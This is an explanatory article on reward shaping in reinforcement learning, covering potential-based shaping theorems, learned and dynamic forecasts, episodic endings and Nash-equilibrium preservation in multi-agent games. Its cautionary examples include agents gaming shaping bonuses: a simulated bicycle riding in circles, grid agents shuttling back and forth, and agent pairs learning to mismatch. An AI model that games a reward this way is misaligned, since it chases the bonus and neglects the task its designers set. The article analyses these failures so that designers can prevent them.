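# Reward shaping from imperfect predictions in multi-agent reinforcement learning

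## Shaping rewards, forecasts and several learners

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to earn numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds extra rewards during training to guide the agent and speed up its learning. These extra rewards usually come from an estimate, such as how promising the agent's position is, what another agent will do, or how well a team will fare. The estimate may be a designer's guess or the output of a second learning system, and in both cases it is partly wrong. Since the 1990s, researchers have learned a good deal about how such errors affect a single learner, but rather less about how they affect several agents learning at once.

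### The vocabulary of a single learner

A small soccer game illustrates most of the terms. Littman used it as a test bed in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Two players move on a four-by-five grid, one of them has the ball, and carrying the ball into the correct goal earns a point.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In the soccer game it consists of the two players' squares and who has the ball, which makes 760 possible states. An *action* is a choice open to the agent in a state. In soccer the agent can step north, south, east or west, or stand still. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in every state, and it may involve chance. For example, one line of a policy could be "with a defender straight ahead, stand still half the time and otherwise step south."

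Rewards that come later count for less. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With Littman's setting of 0.9, a goal ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a point now. γ can also be read as the probability that the game continues after the current move. The *return* is the sum of all future discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a player who scores two steps from now and never again has a return of 0.81. A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, and it is higher for an attacker beside an open goal than for one in midfield. Q(s, a) gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

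If the opponent never changes its policy, the player faces a Markov decision process, a problem in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Every such process has at least one optimal policy, which no other policy beats from any state.

Finding that policy from experience is slow when rewards are *sparse*, that is, zero almost everywhere. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms that Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after each step:

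Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the table starts at zero and the agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal. Every entry then stays at zero until the agent first reaches a goal. That changes only the entry for the final move, and the entry for the move before it can gain value only when the agent repeats that move. Reaching the first goal may also take a long time. An agent that steps back and forth at random from the closed end of a corridor needs 400 steps on average to reach an exit 20 steps away, and 1,600 if the exit is 40 steps away.

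### When the other agents learn too

The theory behind this picture allows only one learner. As Littman pointed out, it treats anything else that acts as part of the environment, whose behaviour has to stay fixed. A *Markov game*, which game theorists call a stochastic game, removes that restriction. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. The soccer game is a Markov game whose two reward functions are exact opposites. In a team game all agents share one reward function, and many games combine opposed and shared interests.

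With several agents, how well a policy does depends on who else is playing, so "best policy" has no clear meaning unless the other players are specified. Littman trained one player by Q-learning against an opponent that moved at random. That player then won 99.4% of its games against a random opponent, 26.1% against a hand-written one, and none against one trained specifically to beat it.

The usual substitute for a best policy is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor have two good equilibria, both keeping left or both keeping right, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them. *Markov (aka stochastic) games* (Farina, 2024) gives the proof that every discounted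 Markov game with finitely many states, actions and players has at least one equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state.

A step in that proof also helps to explain why learning gets harder. Hold every policy fixed except agent i's, and agent i is back in an ordinary Markov decision process, whose rewards are averages over what the others do:

r̃ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

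The sum is over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ, and π₋ᵢ denotes their policies. The transition probabilities are averaged in the same way. As the other agents learn, π₋ᵢ changes, and so does the problem agent i is trying to solve. Agent i's old experience then comes from games with partners or opponents who have since changed how they play.

Sparse rewards make this worse. Suppose a team earns its reward only when each of four agents picks the right one of five actions in the same step. Agents acting at random succeed once in 625 tries on average, compared with once in five for a single agent. Before they succeed again, one of them may have changed its policy. A shared reward also doesn't show which agent earned it, so an agent that did nothing gets the same reinforcement as one that contributed. Devlin lists this credit assignment problem among the main obstacles in the field, along with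 the exponential growth of the joint state and action space as agents are added.

Two Q-learners trained against each other can still learn successfully, although Littman remarks that this training has no mathematical justification and that both agents tend to stop improving too early. One player from such a pair won 76.3% of its games against the hand-written opponent, which Littman attributed partly to luck. The same player never scored against an opponent that had trained to beat it.

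### Shaping, and the bicycle that went in circles

Reward shaping addresses the sparseness directly by adding more frequent rewards during training. The *task reward* R defines what the agent is meant to achieve. The designer adds a *shaping reward* F, and the agent learns from the sum R′ = R + F. The final evaluation still uses R alone. For example, a soccer player might earn a tenth of a point for every step towards the goal with the ball, giving it feedback from its first move.

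A bonus for progress is also the classic example of shaping gone wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, set an agent to learn two things on a simulated bicycle, to stay upright and to ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but, in a passage that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes, "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Roughly half of each circle led towards the goal and earned the bonus, and the other half cost nothing. The learning algorithm had worked properly on the rewards it was given. (Devlin's retelling has the agent circling for a balance bonus, but the original wording is about progress.)

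Klassen simplifies the case to four positions in a row with a goal beyond the last. Each step along the row gives a reward of −1, and stepping into the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward step along the row raises its reward to +2, while a backward step still gives −1. A step forward and a step back therefore give a net reward of 1. Without discounting, an agent can repeat this forever and collect more reward than it would by going to the goal.

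With discounting, shuttling back and forth forever is worth (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²) to an agent that starts beside the goal, which exceeds 100 only when γ is above about 0.995. The same bonus is therefore harmless at γ = 0.99 but ruinous at γ = 0.999. The damage a shaping reward does depends on the rest of the learning problem as well as on the reward itself.

A shaping reward that the agent receives unchanged, like this one, is a *direct bonus*. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known "bugs" of this sort to shaping rewards not derived from a potential, a number for each state that indicates how promising it is. Potential-based shaping rewards the agent with the discounted change in that number, so an agent that retreats loses what it gained by advancing.

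### What a forecast estimates, and where it enters training

Designers rarely know the true quantity they would like to reward, so they compute the shaping reward from a *forecast*, meaning any learned or guessed estimate. A forecast may estimate the value of a state, the behaviour or reward of another agent, or an outcome for the whole group.

Klassen describes a grid world with a simple forecast of a state's value. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. From most squares the agent can expect about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so a square eight moves from the goal gets an estimated value of −8/0.8 = −10. The estimate is less accurate beside walls because the formula doesn't account for how they change the effect of a random move.

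A shaping reward can depend on a prediction of another agent's behaviour. In the soccer game, for example, a good defensive move is to stand on the square the attacker wants to enter. A designer could train a model to predict the attacker's next square and reward the defender for standing on it. When the model is wrong, the defender is rewarded for standing on the wrong square and leaving the attacker's path open.

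Group outcomes raise a different difficulty, which difference rewards illustrate. A difference reward gives an agent the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that agent. Devlin gives the formula as Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z − zᵢ), where G is the team's reward, z is what all the agents did and zᵢ is agent i's part in it. The second term describes an outcome that never happened, so it has to be forecast unless the designer can compute it exactly.

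A forecast can also enter training by routes other than a shaping reward, and an error then has different effects.

| Route | What the agent learns to maximise | What a wrong forecast can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping reward | R + F | Draw the agent away from the task, with R still pulling towards it |
| Reward replacement | The learned reward alone | Set the wrong goal, with no task reward in training to correct it |
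| Auxiliary prediction loss | R | Distort the features that the agent's network learns |
| Input to the policy | R | Mislead the agent until it learns how far to rely on the forecast |

*Reward replacement* is familiar from training language models on human preferences, where a reward model learns from people's comparisons to score whole responses, and its scores serve as the reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes this from shaping with good reason. The theorems about shaping compare the best policy under R + F with the best policy under R, and they do not carry over to a substitute reward without a proof of how it relates to the original task.

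An *auxiliary prediction loss* is an extra training objective for the agent's neural network. For example, the network that picks the defender's moves might also predict the attacker's next move, with training adjusting its weights to reduce the prediction error. This may give the network more useful internal features, but the agent earns no reward for predicting well.

When the forecast is an *input*, the defender observes "attacker goes south, 70%" alongside the positions on the board. If that number is worthless, the agent can learn from the task reward to ignore it. It can't do the same when the forecast sets a direct bonus, because the forecast is then part of what the agent is trying to maximise.

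### Two questions about any shaping reward

Bahrpeyma organises the theory of shaping around two questions, whether shaping changes which policy is best and whether it changes how fast the agent finds a good one. The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. A shaping reward that is the same at every step of an endless task leaves the best policy unchanged but doesn't help the agent find it. Klassen's forward bonus shows the agent which way to go from its first step, but without discounting it makes reaching the goal worse than not reaching it. Theory has answered much of the first question under stated conditions but far less of the second, which relies more on experiments.

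With several learners, the first question becomes whether the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original. Speed alone is too narrow a measure for the second question, since agents that learn quickly may settle on a poor equilibrium when a better one was available. Some designers add rewards to change the game, for example so that selfish agents will cooperate, and for them an unchanged set of equilibria would be a failure.

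## Why a wrong potential can leave the best policy unchanged

An agent makes a single choice between two actions. One leads to state X and the other to state Y, and neither earns a reward. The next step ends the episode and earns 10 from X or 8 from Y. With γ = 0.9, those rewards are worth 9 and 7.2 at the start, so X is the better choice. However, the designer has a bad forecast, with Φ(X) = 2 and Φ(Y) = 9.

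Suppose the designer adds the forecast to the reward as a direct bonus on arrival. The route through X is then worth 9 + 2 = 11, and the route through Y is worth 7.2 + 9 = 16.2. The agent learns to go to Y and gets 1.8 less task return every time.

Potential-based shaping uses the same wrong numbers as potentials in F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The start and terminal states have potential 0. Moving to Y gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1. Leaving Y gives 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9, which is worth −8.1 at the start because it comes one step later. For X, the two amounts are 1.8 and −1.8. The shaping rewards cancel on both routes, so X is still worth 9 and Y 7.2, and the agent still does best by choosing X.

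### The telescoping sum

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this cancellation holds for any fixed function Φ of the state. If F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then a policy is optimal under R + F exactly when it is optimal under R.

To see why, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up its discounted shaping rewards:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to T − 1

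Every state in between appears twice. Arriving at s₁ contributes +γΦ(s₁), and leaving it one step later contributes −γΦ(s₁). Only the two ends survive. In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero while Φ stays bounded, so the whole effect of shaping on the return is −Φ(s₀). The agent has no influence over that number, because it is already in s₀ when it makes its first choice. The same argument applies from any state onwards, so for every policy

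V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where the primes mark values under the shaped reward. Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state can't change which action has the highest value. Nothing in the proof requires Φ to be accurate.

Klassen points out that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, because the identities hold for every policy. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best shaped return also falls 0.1 short of the best task return. This is useful because learners rarely find an exactly optimal policy.

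The result also explains what went wrong with the bicycle. In Klassen's simplified row of positions, the designer can replace the forward bonus of 3 with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, a forward step now gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward step gives −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip therefore gives a total reward of −2, as in the original task.

With discounting, a loop of L steps from s back to s earns a shaping reward of (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. The agent still can't gain by looping, because the total shaping reward over its whole path remains −Φ(s₀). A bonus that rewards progress and ignores retreat has no such limit. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) calculates that, under such a bonus on a nine-by-nine grid with γ = 0.99, shuttling between two neighbouring squares is worth about 2.0, while reaching the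 goal earns at most 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 20 agents with a bonus of this kind, and none learned the task.

The theorem has a precursor in operations research. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

### How much the converse rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have the potential form, then for at least some transition probabilities and some task reward, every policy that is optimal with the addition is suboptimal without it. A designer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities therefore has to use a potential to guarantee that the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

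A direct bonus does not necessarily change the best policy in a given task. In the X/Y problem, X remains the better choice as long as Y's bonus exceeds X's by less than 1.8. But the designer can't know whether a bonus meets this condition without knowing the gap between the true values.

Most designers know something about the dynamics, but that knowledge may not let them use other kinds of shaping. The original converse assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other, which in a grid world includes teleportation. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that the converse holds under a much weaker assumption. It requires only that, wherever two different next states are possible, separate actions could lead to them. So if a designer knows that the task is a grid but not where the walls are, bounded potential shaping is still the only kind of added reward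 that preserves the optimal policies for every task reward and every arrangement of walls.

### A potential as a starting guess

A bad forecast doesn't matter in the end because using it as a potential has the same effect on a Q-learner as changing its initial Q-values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows this by comparing two learners. One starts with the table Q₀(s, a) and receives potential-based shaping rewards, computed from the potential Φ, in addition to the task reward. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. If both go through the same sequence of experiences, they make the same updates to their tables.

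The proof is by induction. Suppose the corrections have matched so far, so that the second table still equals the first plus Φ. After a step from s to s′ with task reward r, the shaped learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The other learner's error is r + γ max[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]. Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can be taken outside the maximum, which shows that the two learners' errors are equal. Their next corrections are therefore equal too.

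A wrong potential is thus equivalent to a wrong initial guess, which experience can overwrite. In the X/Y problem, the second learner starts with an entry of 2 for X, 9 for Y, and 0 for both actions at the start. With a learning rate of 1, trying each route once changes its entries at the start to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for going to X and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for going to Y, and changes the entries for X and Y to 10 and 8. A second trip along each route corrects the start entries to 9 and 7.2. However, an agent that stopped exploring after the first two trips would keep going to Y, because 8.1 would fall only to 7.2, which is still above 1.8, and it would never correct the entry for X at the start. The theorem guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, but whether a learner reaches it still depends on exploration.

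The equivalence holds only if the two learners choose actions based on the differences between Q-values in a state, not their absolute size. Greedy, ε-greedy (greedy except for an occasional random action) and softmax selection all do this. Wiewiora extended the result to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods, but left open what happens in continuous state spaces, where the learner can't store a separate number for each state.

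Later work found similar results for other algorithms. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly and often subtract a *baseline* from the estimated return to make the adjustments less noisy. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that potential-based shaping amounts to using Φ(s) as that baseline. In actor-critic methods, a critic estimates state values and the policy learns from the critic's errors. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic learns V − Φ instead of V when shaping is added, its errors are the same as without shaping.

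That identity is exact only when rewards are not rescaled during training, but their software, like many deep learning set-ups, rescales them. It also requires a critic that can represent V − Φ. Their agent sees only a small area around itself, but its potential depends on its position in the whole grid, so the critic has to estimate V − Φ without fully observing what Φ depends on.

### When episodes end

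The proof for endless tasks relied on the term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishing. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that when an episode stops after N steps, the shaped return is the task return plus γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), where the final state s_N depends on what the agent did.

Suppose Y's terminal state has a potential of 5 instead of 0. Leaving Y then gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 9 = −4.5, so the agent keeps part of what it gained on arrival. The route through Y is now worth 7.2 + 8.1 − 4.05 = 11.25, compared with 9 for X, and the guarantee fails. Grześ gives a more extreme example, in which one terminal state has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first has the higher return for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

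The failure comes from stopping the sum too early. One can also model a terminal state as a state that the agent enters and never leaves. If its potential is 5, the agent gets a shaping reward of (0.9 − 1) × 5 = −0.5 on every further step. Discounted to the start, these deductions total −4.05, which exactly cancels Y's unearned surplus. If the episode ends at the terminal state, the deductions never occur and the surplus remains.

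The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops. A trajectory that only passes through the same state can use its normal potential. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward, rather than the potential, to zero on the final step, but that doesn't work. In the X/Y problem it would leave the first step's shaping in place, giving 10.8 for X and 15.3 for Y. When Φ is learned, the designer has to set these potentials to zero explicitly, because learning doesn't ensure it.

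If terminal potentials are zero and the others are negative, any step that ends the episode earns a positive shaping reward, even if the agent dies. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested agents on a grid with a line of lava that ends the episode without reward. One of their potentials was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earns a shaping reward of about +0.5, compared with about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The shaping rewards still add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so entering the lava is never optimal. But this potential more than doubled the number of deaths early in training.

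Raising every non-terminal potential by a constant c does not change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma warns that such a shift changes the incentive to terminate, and it does lower the reward on the final step by c. However, Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that it lowers the return of every episode ending in a terminal state by the same c, so the ranking of these episodes stays the same.

#### Time limits

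Many training runs also end episodes after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a limit of 324 steps. With γ = 0.99, the leftover factor γ³²⁴ is about 0.04, so the difference between two policies' returns can shift by at most 0.08 times the largest absolute potential. With γ = 0.999, the same limit would allow a shift of up to about 1.45 times that potential.

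Canonaco and colleagues asked when the ranking of policies survives such a limit. In tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, it survives among all policies that get there within the limit of H steps. For other tasks they derived a sufficient length. Let Δ be the gap in value between the best policy and the second best, let rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and let potentials lie between 0 and Φ_max. The best policy stays best if

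H > log_γ [Δ / (Φ_max + R_max/(1 − γ))].

For example, with γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1, potentials up to 100 and a gap of 1, the limit H has to be at least 528 steps. Halving the gap raises this minimum by 69 steps. The designer normally doesn't know the gap, so the formula is more useful for seeing which quantities affect the limit than for setting it.

If the learner treats a time limit as a real ending, with no value beyond it, Grześ's rule applies and the potential Φ should be set to zero there. If the learner instead adds an estimate of the value that would have followed, the episode hasn't really ended and Φ should keep its normal value. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents added such an estimate.

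### Forecasts revised during training

So far Φ has been fixed, but a learned forecast usually improves as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the theorem to this case. If Φ_k is the potential in force at step k, the shaping reward for the move from s to s′ is

F = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s).

When the agent arrives at s′, it gains the potential that s′ has at that time. It loses the same amount on the next move, when the index has advanced by one. The sum therefore telescopes as before, leaving −Φ₀(s₀) and a final term that vanishes in endless tasks with bounded potentials, or in episodes with zero terminal potentials. The same pairing of gains and losses also preserves the equilibria of a multi-agent game.

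If the potential changes during an episode, the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state must be the one that was added when it arrived. Suppose the agent arrives at Y when Φ(Y) = 9, and the forecast drops to 6 before it leaves. With the correct pairing, it gains 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 on arrival and later loses 8.1. If the program instead uses the newest potential for both terms of each move, the agent still gains 8.1 but loses only 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The difference of 2.7 raises the value of the route through Y from 7.2 to 9.9, which beats X. Either forecast would have been harmless if it had stayed fixed, so updating the potential only between episodes avoids the problem.

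Devlin and Kudenko also proved that no initial Q-table can reproduce a potential that changes in this way, as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) note in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. Therefore, only a fixed potential can be treated as a bad initial guess that experience overwrites. A dynamic potential can keep introducing new errors throughout training, even though these errors cancel along each path.

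#### Potentials that depend on the learner

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses the dynamic theorem to justify improving a potential throughout training, whether or not the potential is correct. In such systems, changes in Φ often depend on the learner's own data or estimates, and Bahrpeyma argues that the theorem then covers less than people often assume.

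If Φ changes on a fixed schedule, adding the time to the state restores an ordinary decision process. Adding visit counts to the state does the same for a potential based on them. But if Φ depends on the weights of the learner's value network, the contents of its memory or its current policy, the enlarged state has to include all of those. The shaping rewards still cancel along the path the agent takes, but the same action in the same original state can earn different shaping rewards at different times, for reasons that state doesn't record. A proof about the enlarged process therefore doesn't prove that the optimal policies of the original task are unchanged, and Bahrpeyma cautions against presenting it that way.

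Bahrpeyma reports a weaker guarantee from Lidayan and colleagues (2025) for potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, are bounded and only increase during training. Such a potential eventually has little room left to rise, and from then on the best policy under the shaped reward comes as close as desired to the best task return.

#### Replayed experience

Many algorithms store past moves in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes three options for which version of the potential to use when learning from an old move.

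| Shaping reward for a stored move | Does the cancellation hold? | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both original potentials | Yes, along the original path | A batch mixes moves from many versions of Φ, so the learner's target keeps shifting |
| Recompute both with the current Φ | Yes, as for a fixed potential at that moment | Each revision of Φ gives the learner a new shaped problem |
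| Recompute only Φ(s′) and keep the old Φ(s) | No | Gains on arrival no longer match losses on departure |

In the X/Y problem, suppose the forecast for Y rises from 9 to 12 after the agent has stored both moves through Y. If the learner recomputes only the arrival term, arriving at Y adds 10.8, while the stored term for leaving Y still subtracts 8.1. The route through Y is again worth 9.9, so the learner prefers it to X.

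One possible compromise is to update the potential only at set intervals and empty the buffer each time, which wastes some data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options. The choice doesn't arise for algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but their targets still change whenever Φ does.

### Making potentials out of other signals

Designers often have advice about actions, such as "push the cart towards the side where the pole is leaning", and a potential over states can't express it directly. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) therefore let the potential depend on the action as well, with F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The telescoping sum then leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. To recover the original choice, the agent has to pick the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), as Behboudian and colleagues explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping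 from Arbitrary Advice* (2020).

If the agent doesn't add the potentials back before choosing an action, good advice can lead it to the wrong choice. Suppose the designer correctly favours X and gives the action leading there a potential of 9, against 2 for the action leading to Y. All other potentials are 0. The shaped values are 9 − 9 = 0 for X and 7.2 − 2 = 5.2 for Y, so an agent that looks only at Q′ picks Y. Adding the potentials back restores the original values of 9 and 7.2, so the agent picks X.

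*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to convert any bonus R† into a potential automatically. The agent learns a second value function Φ alongside its main one, using −R† as the reward. Once Φ has converged, it satisfies Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)], so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals R†(s, a) on average. This seemed to let designers choose any bonus and still have the invariance guarantee.

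They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a bonus for moving right or down, towards the goal. Over 100 episodes, agents that received the unconverted bonus got worse as they learned to collect it in loops, while agents that received the converted version learned faster than agents without shaping. The method also did best in a pole-balancing task.

The invariance claim was nevertheless wrong. It assumed that because Φ starts at zero, there is nothing to add back when choosing an action, but this is true only for the first action of a trajectory. At a later step t, the leftover term is −Φ_t(s_t, a_t), and Φ_t is no longer zero. When the method succeeds in making the shaping reward equal R† on average at every step, the agent in effect learns from R + R†, which is the same as adding the bonus directly. Behboudian and colleagues proved that the conversion can change the optimal policy,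 and Harutyunyan co-authored their 2022 paper on it. Their alternative, PIES, gradually reduces the influence of the advice to zero. This recovers the original task but leaves the agent without guidance late in training.

Forbes and colleagues took a different approach for *intrinsic motivation*, which means rewarding an agent for things like visiting new states or encountering events it failed to predict. Such bonuses can distract an agent badly. In one well-known experiment, an agent kept watching a screen of random images because it could never predict them. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, gives the agent each bonus as it comes, then subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting, on the last step of the episode. With the bad forecast from the X/Y problem as the bonus, an agent that goes to Y receives 9 on arrival and loses 9/0.9 = 10 on the final step. Discounted to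 the start, that loss is −9, so it cancels the bonus and the value of going to Y is again 7.2.

Subtracting the bonuses leaves the best policy unchanged provided that no bonus depends on the agent's later actions, which excludes most bonuses for keeping future options open. In two small grid environments, the method kept agents from settling on suboptimal policies and sometimes sped up training. A more general version, generalized reward matching, can spread the subtraction over several steps, as long as it removes every bonus in full by the end of the episode.

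A large deduction at the end of a long episode may undo much of the encouragement the bonus was meant to give. Bahrpeyma reports that on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, these corrections did no better than exploration without any bonus. ADOPS, a 2025 method from Forbes's group, kept the benefit of the bonus in that game. It uses the agent's own value estimates to compare actions, and adjusts the bonus only where the bonus would make a worse action look like the better one. Its guarantee assumes that training ends in a stable policy.

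## What shaping preserves and changes when several agents learn

With one learner, a wrong potential can slow training but can't change which policy is best. With several learners, there is usually no single best policy, so any guarantee has to be about Nash equilibria instead. If every agent's shaping reward is potential-based, the shaped Markov game has exactly the same equilibria as the original. However, a game can have several equilibria, some much better than others, and a potential can change which one the agents reach.

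### Why the equilibria stay the same

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved this by holding every policy fixed except agent i's. Agent i then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where potential-based shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, Φᵢ(s). If the policies π* form an equilibrium, agent i can't gain by switching to any other policy πᵢ:

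Vᵢ(s; π*ᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ)

Subtracting Φᵢ(s) from both sides gives the same condition for the shaped game, and adding it back recovers the original. The argument applies to each agent, so the two games have the same equilibria. It also covers near-equilibria. If no agent can gain more than 0.1 by changing its policy in one game, none can in the other.

Each inequality involves only one agent's reward, so the agents can have different potentials, and some can have no shaping. In Littman's soccer game, for example, a designer could shape only the attacker's reward. The two players' rewards would no longer be exact opposites, but the equilibria would be the same.

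Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, reached the same result with a different argument. They treat each state as a one-shot game in which each agent has a payoff table listing its equilibrium Q-value for every combination of actions. Shaping subtracts Φᵢ(s) from every entry in agent i's table, so it doesn't affect how agent i's actions compare.

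A potential may depend on where the other agents are, since their positions are part of the state. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021) extends this to mean-field games, which model a population so large that each agent responds to the distribution of the others rather than to individuals. In these games, the potential can depend on both the agent's own state and the population's distribution, and shaping by the change in that potential preserves the equilibria.

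### What the converse shows

Lu and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary for a general guarantee. If a shaping reward lacks this form, there is some game in which it changes the equilibrium policy. Their example has three states, and only player 1's action matters. From s₁, player 1 can go straight to s₃ or take a detour through s₂. Let Δ be the extra shaping reward on the detour:

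Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃)

Δ is always zero under potential-based shaping with a potential of zero at the final state s₃, because both routes start and end in the same place. If Δ is not zero, we can give the direct route a task reward of Δ/2 and the detour 0. When Δ is positive, the direct route is then better by Δ/2 in the original game but worse by Δ/2 in the shaped one.

For example, suppose a designer gives a direct bonus of 4 for entering s₂ and nothing elsewhere, so Δ = 4. Player 1 should go straight to s₃ for a task reward of 2, but the bonus makes the detour worth 4.

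The other players have no role in this example, so it is the single-agent counterexample placed inside a game. As with one learner, a particular bonus may still leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Shaping with a fixed potential is still equivalent to setting initial Q-values when several agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko extended Wiewiora's proof by including every agent's actions and rewards in the sequence of experiences. If one agent swaps its shaping rewards for the matching initial values, it chooses each action with the same probability as before, so the other agents' experience doesn't change either.

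For a single Q-learner that explores enough, initial values affect only how long learning takes, but when several agents learn together, initial values can also affect which policies they learn. An agent's early choices determine what its partners experience, the partners adapt, and the group may settle into one equilibrium before it has properly tried another. Devlin and Kudenko cite Wellman and Hu, who found that the policies a group learns are highly sensitive to the agents' initial beliefs. They also cite an experiment by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman in which shaping one of two agents was enough to lead the pair to policies with a higher average reward.

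Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small coordination game for two agents. The first agent's opening move takes both agents either to a safe state, which leads to a reward of 9, or to a meeting point, where each agent chooses action a or b. They earn 10 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. The three equilibria are taking the safe route, matching on a, and matching on b. Mismatching is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could take the safe route instead.

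The agents were Q-learners with ε-greedy exploration and no discounting. One pair received no shaping. A second pair had a good potential, with values of 5 at the start, 10 at the meeting point, 15 at the state reached by matching, and 0 elsewhere. A third pair had a bad potential, which gave the 15 to the state reached by mismatching. Each set-up had 100 runs of 100,000 episodes.

Without shaping, the agents ended up matching 72% of the time. With the good potential, they ended up matching 100% of the time, and after 2,000 episodes they were already more likely to match than the unshaped agents ever became. With the bad potential, matching fell to 0%. Those agents settled on the safe route rather than learning to mismatch, even though the potential encouraged mismatching. They did so after about 10,000 episodes, while the unshaped agents took 29,000 to converge.

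The equivalence with initial Q-values suggests why. The agents start out as if mismatching were worth 15 and matching 0. They try mismatching, lose 10, and learn that the meeting point is bad. The first agent then prefers the safe route, which leaves the pair few chances to discover that matching gives a reward of 10.

Another pair of agents received direct bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the start, the meeting point and the mismatch state. These agents did learn to mismatch, which gave the highest total reward but a task reward of −10 per episode. With bonuses included, mismatching earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, matching earned 10 + 10 = 20, and the safe route earned 9. These totals leave out the start bonus, which is the same on every route.

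Compared with matching, the agents received 1 less per episode with the bad potential and 20 less with the direct bonus. The first loss is small only because the reward for the safe route is almost as high as the reward for matching. If the safe route gave a reward of 1, it would still be an equilibrium, and agents stuck there would lose 9 per episode. Because potential-based shaping preserves the original game's equilibria, agents that reach an equilibrium can lose at most the gap between the best and worst ones.

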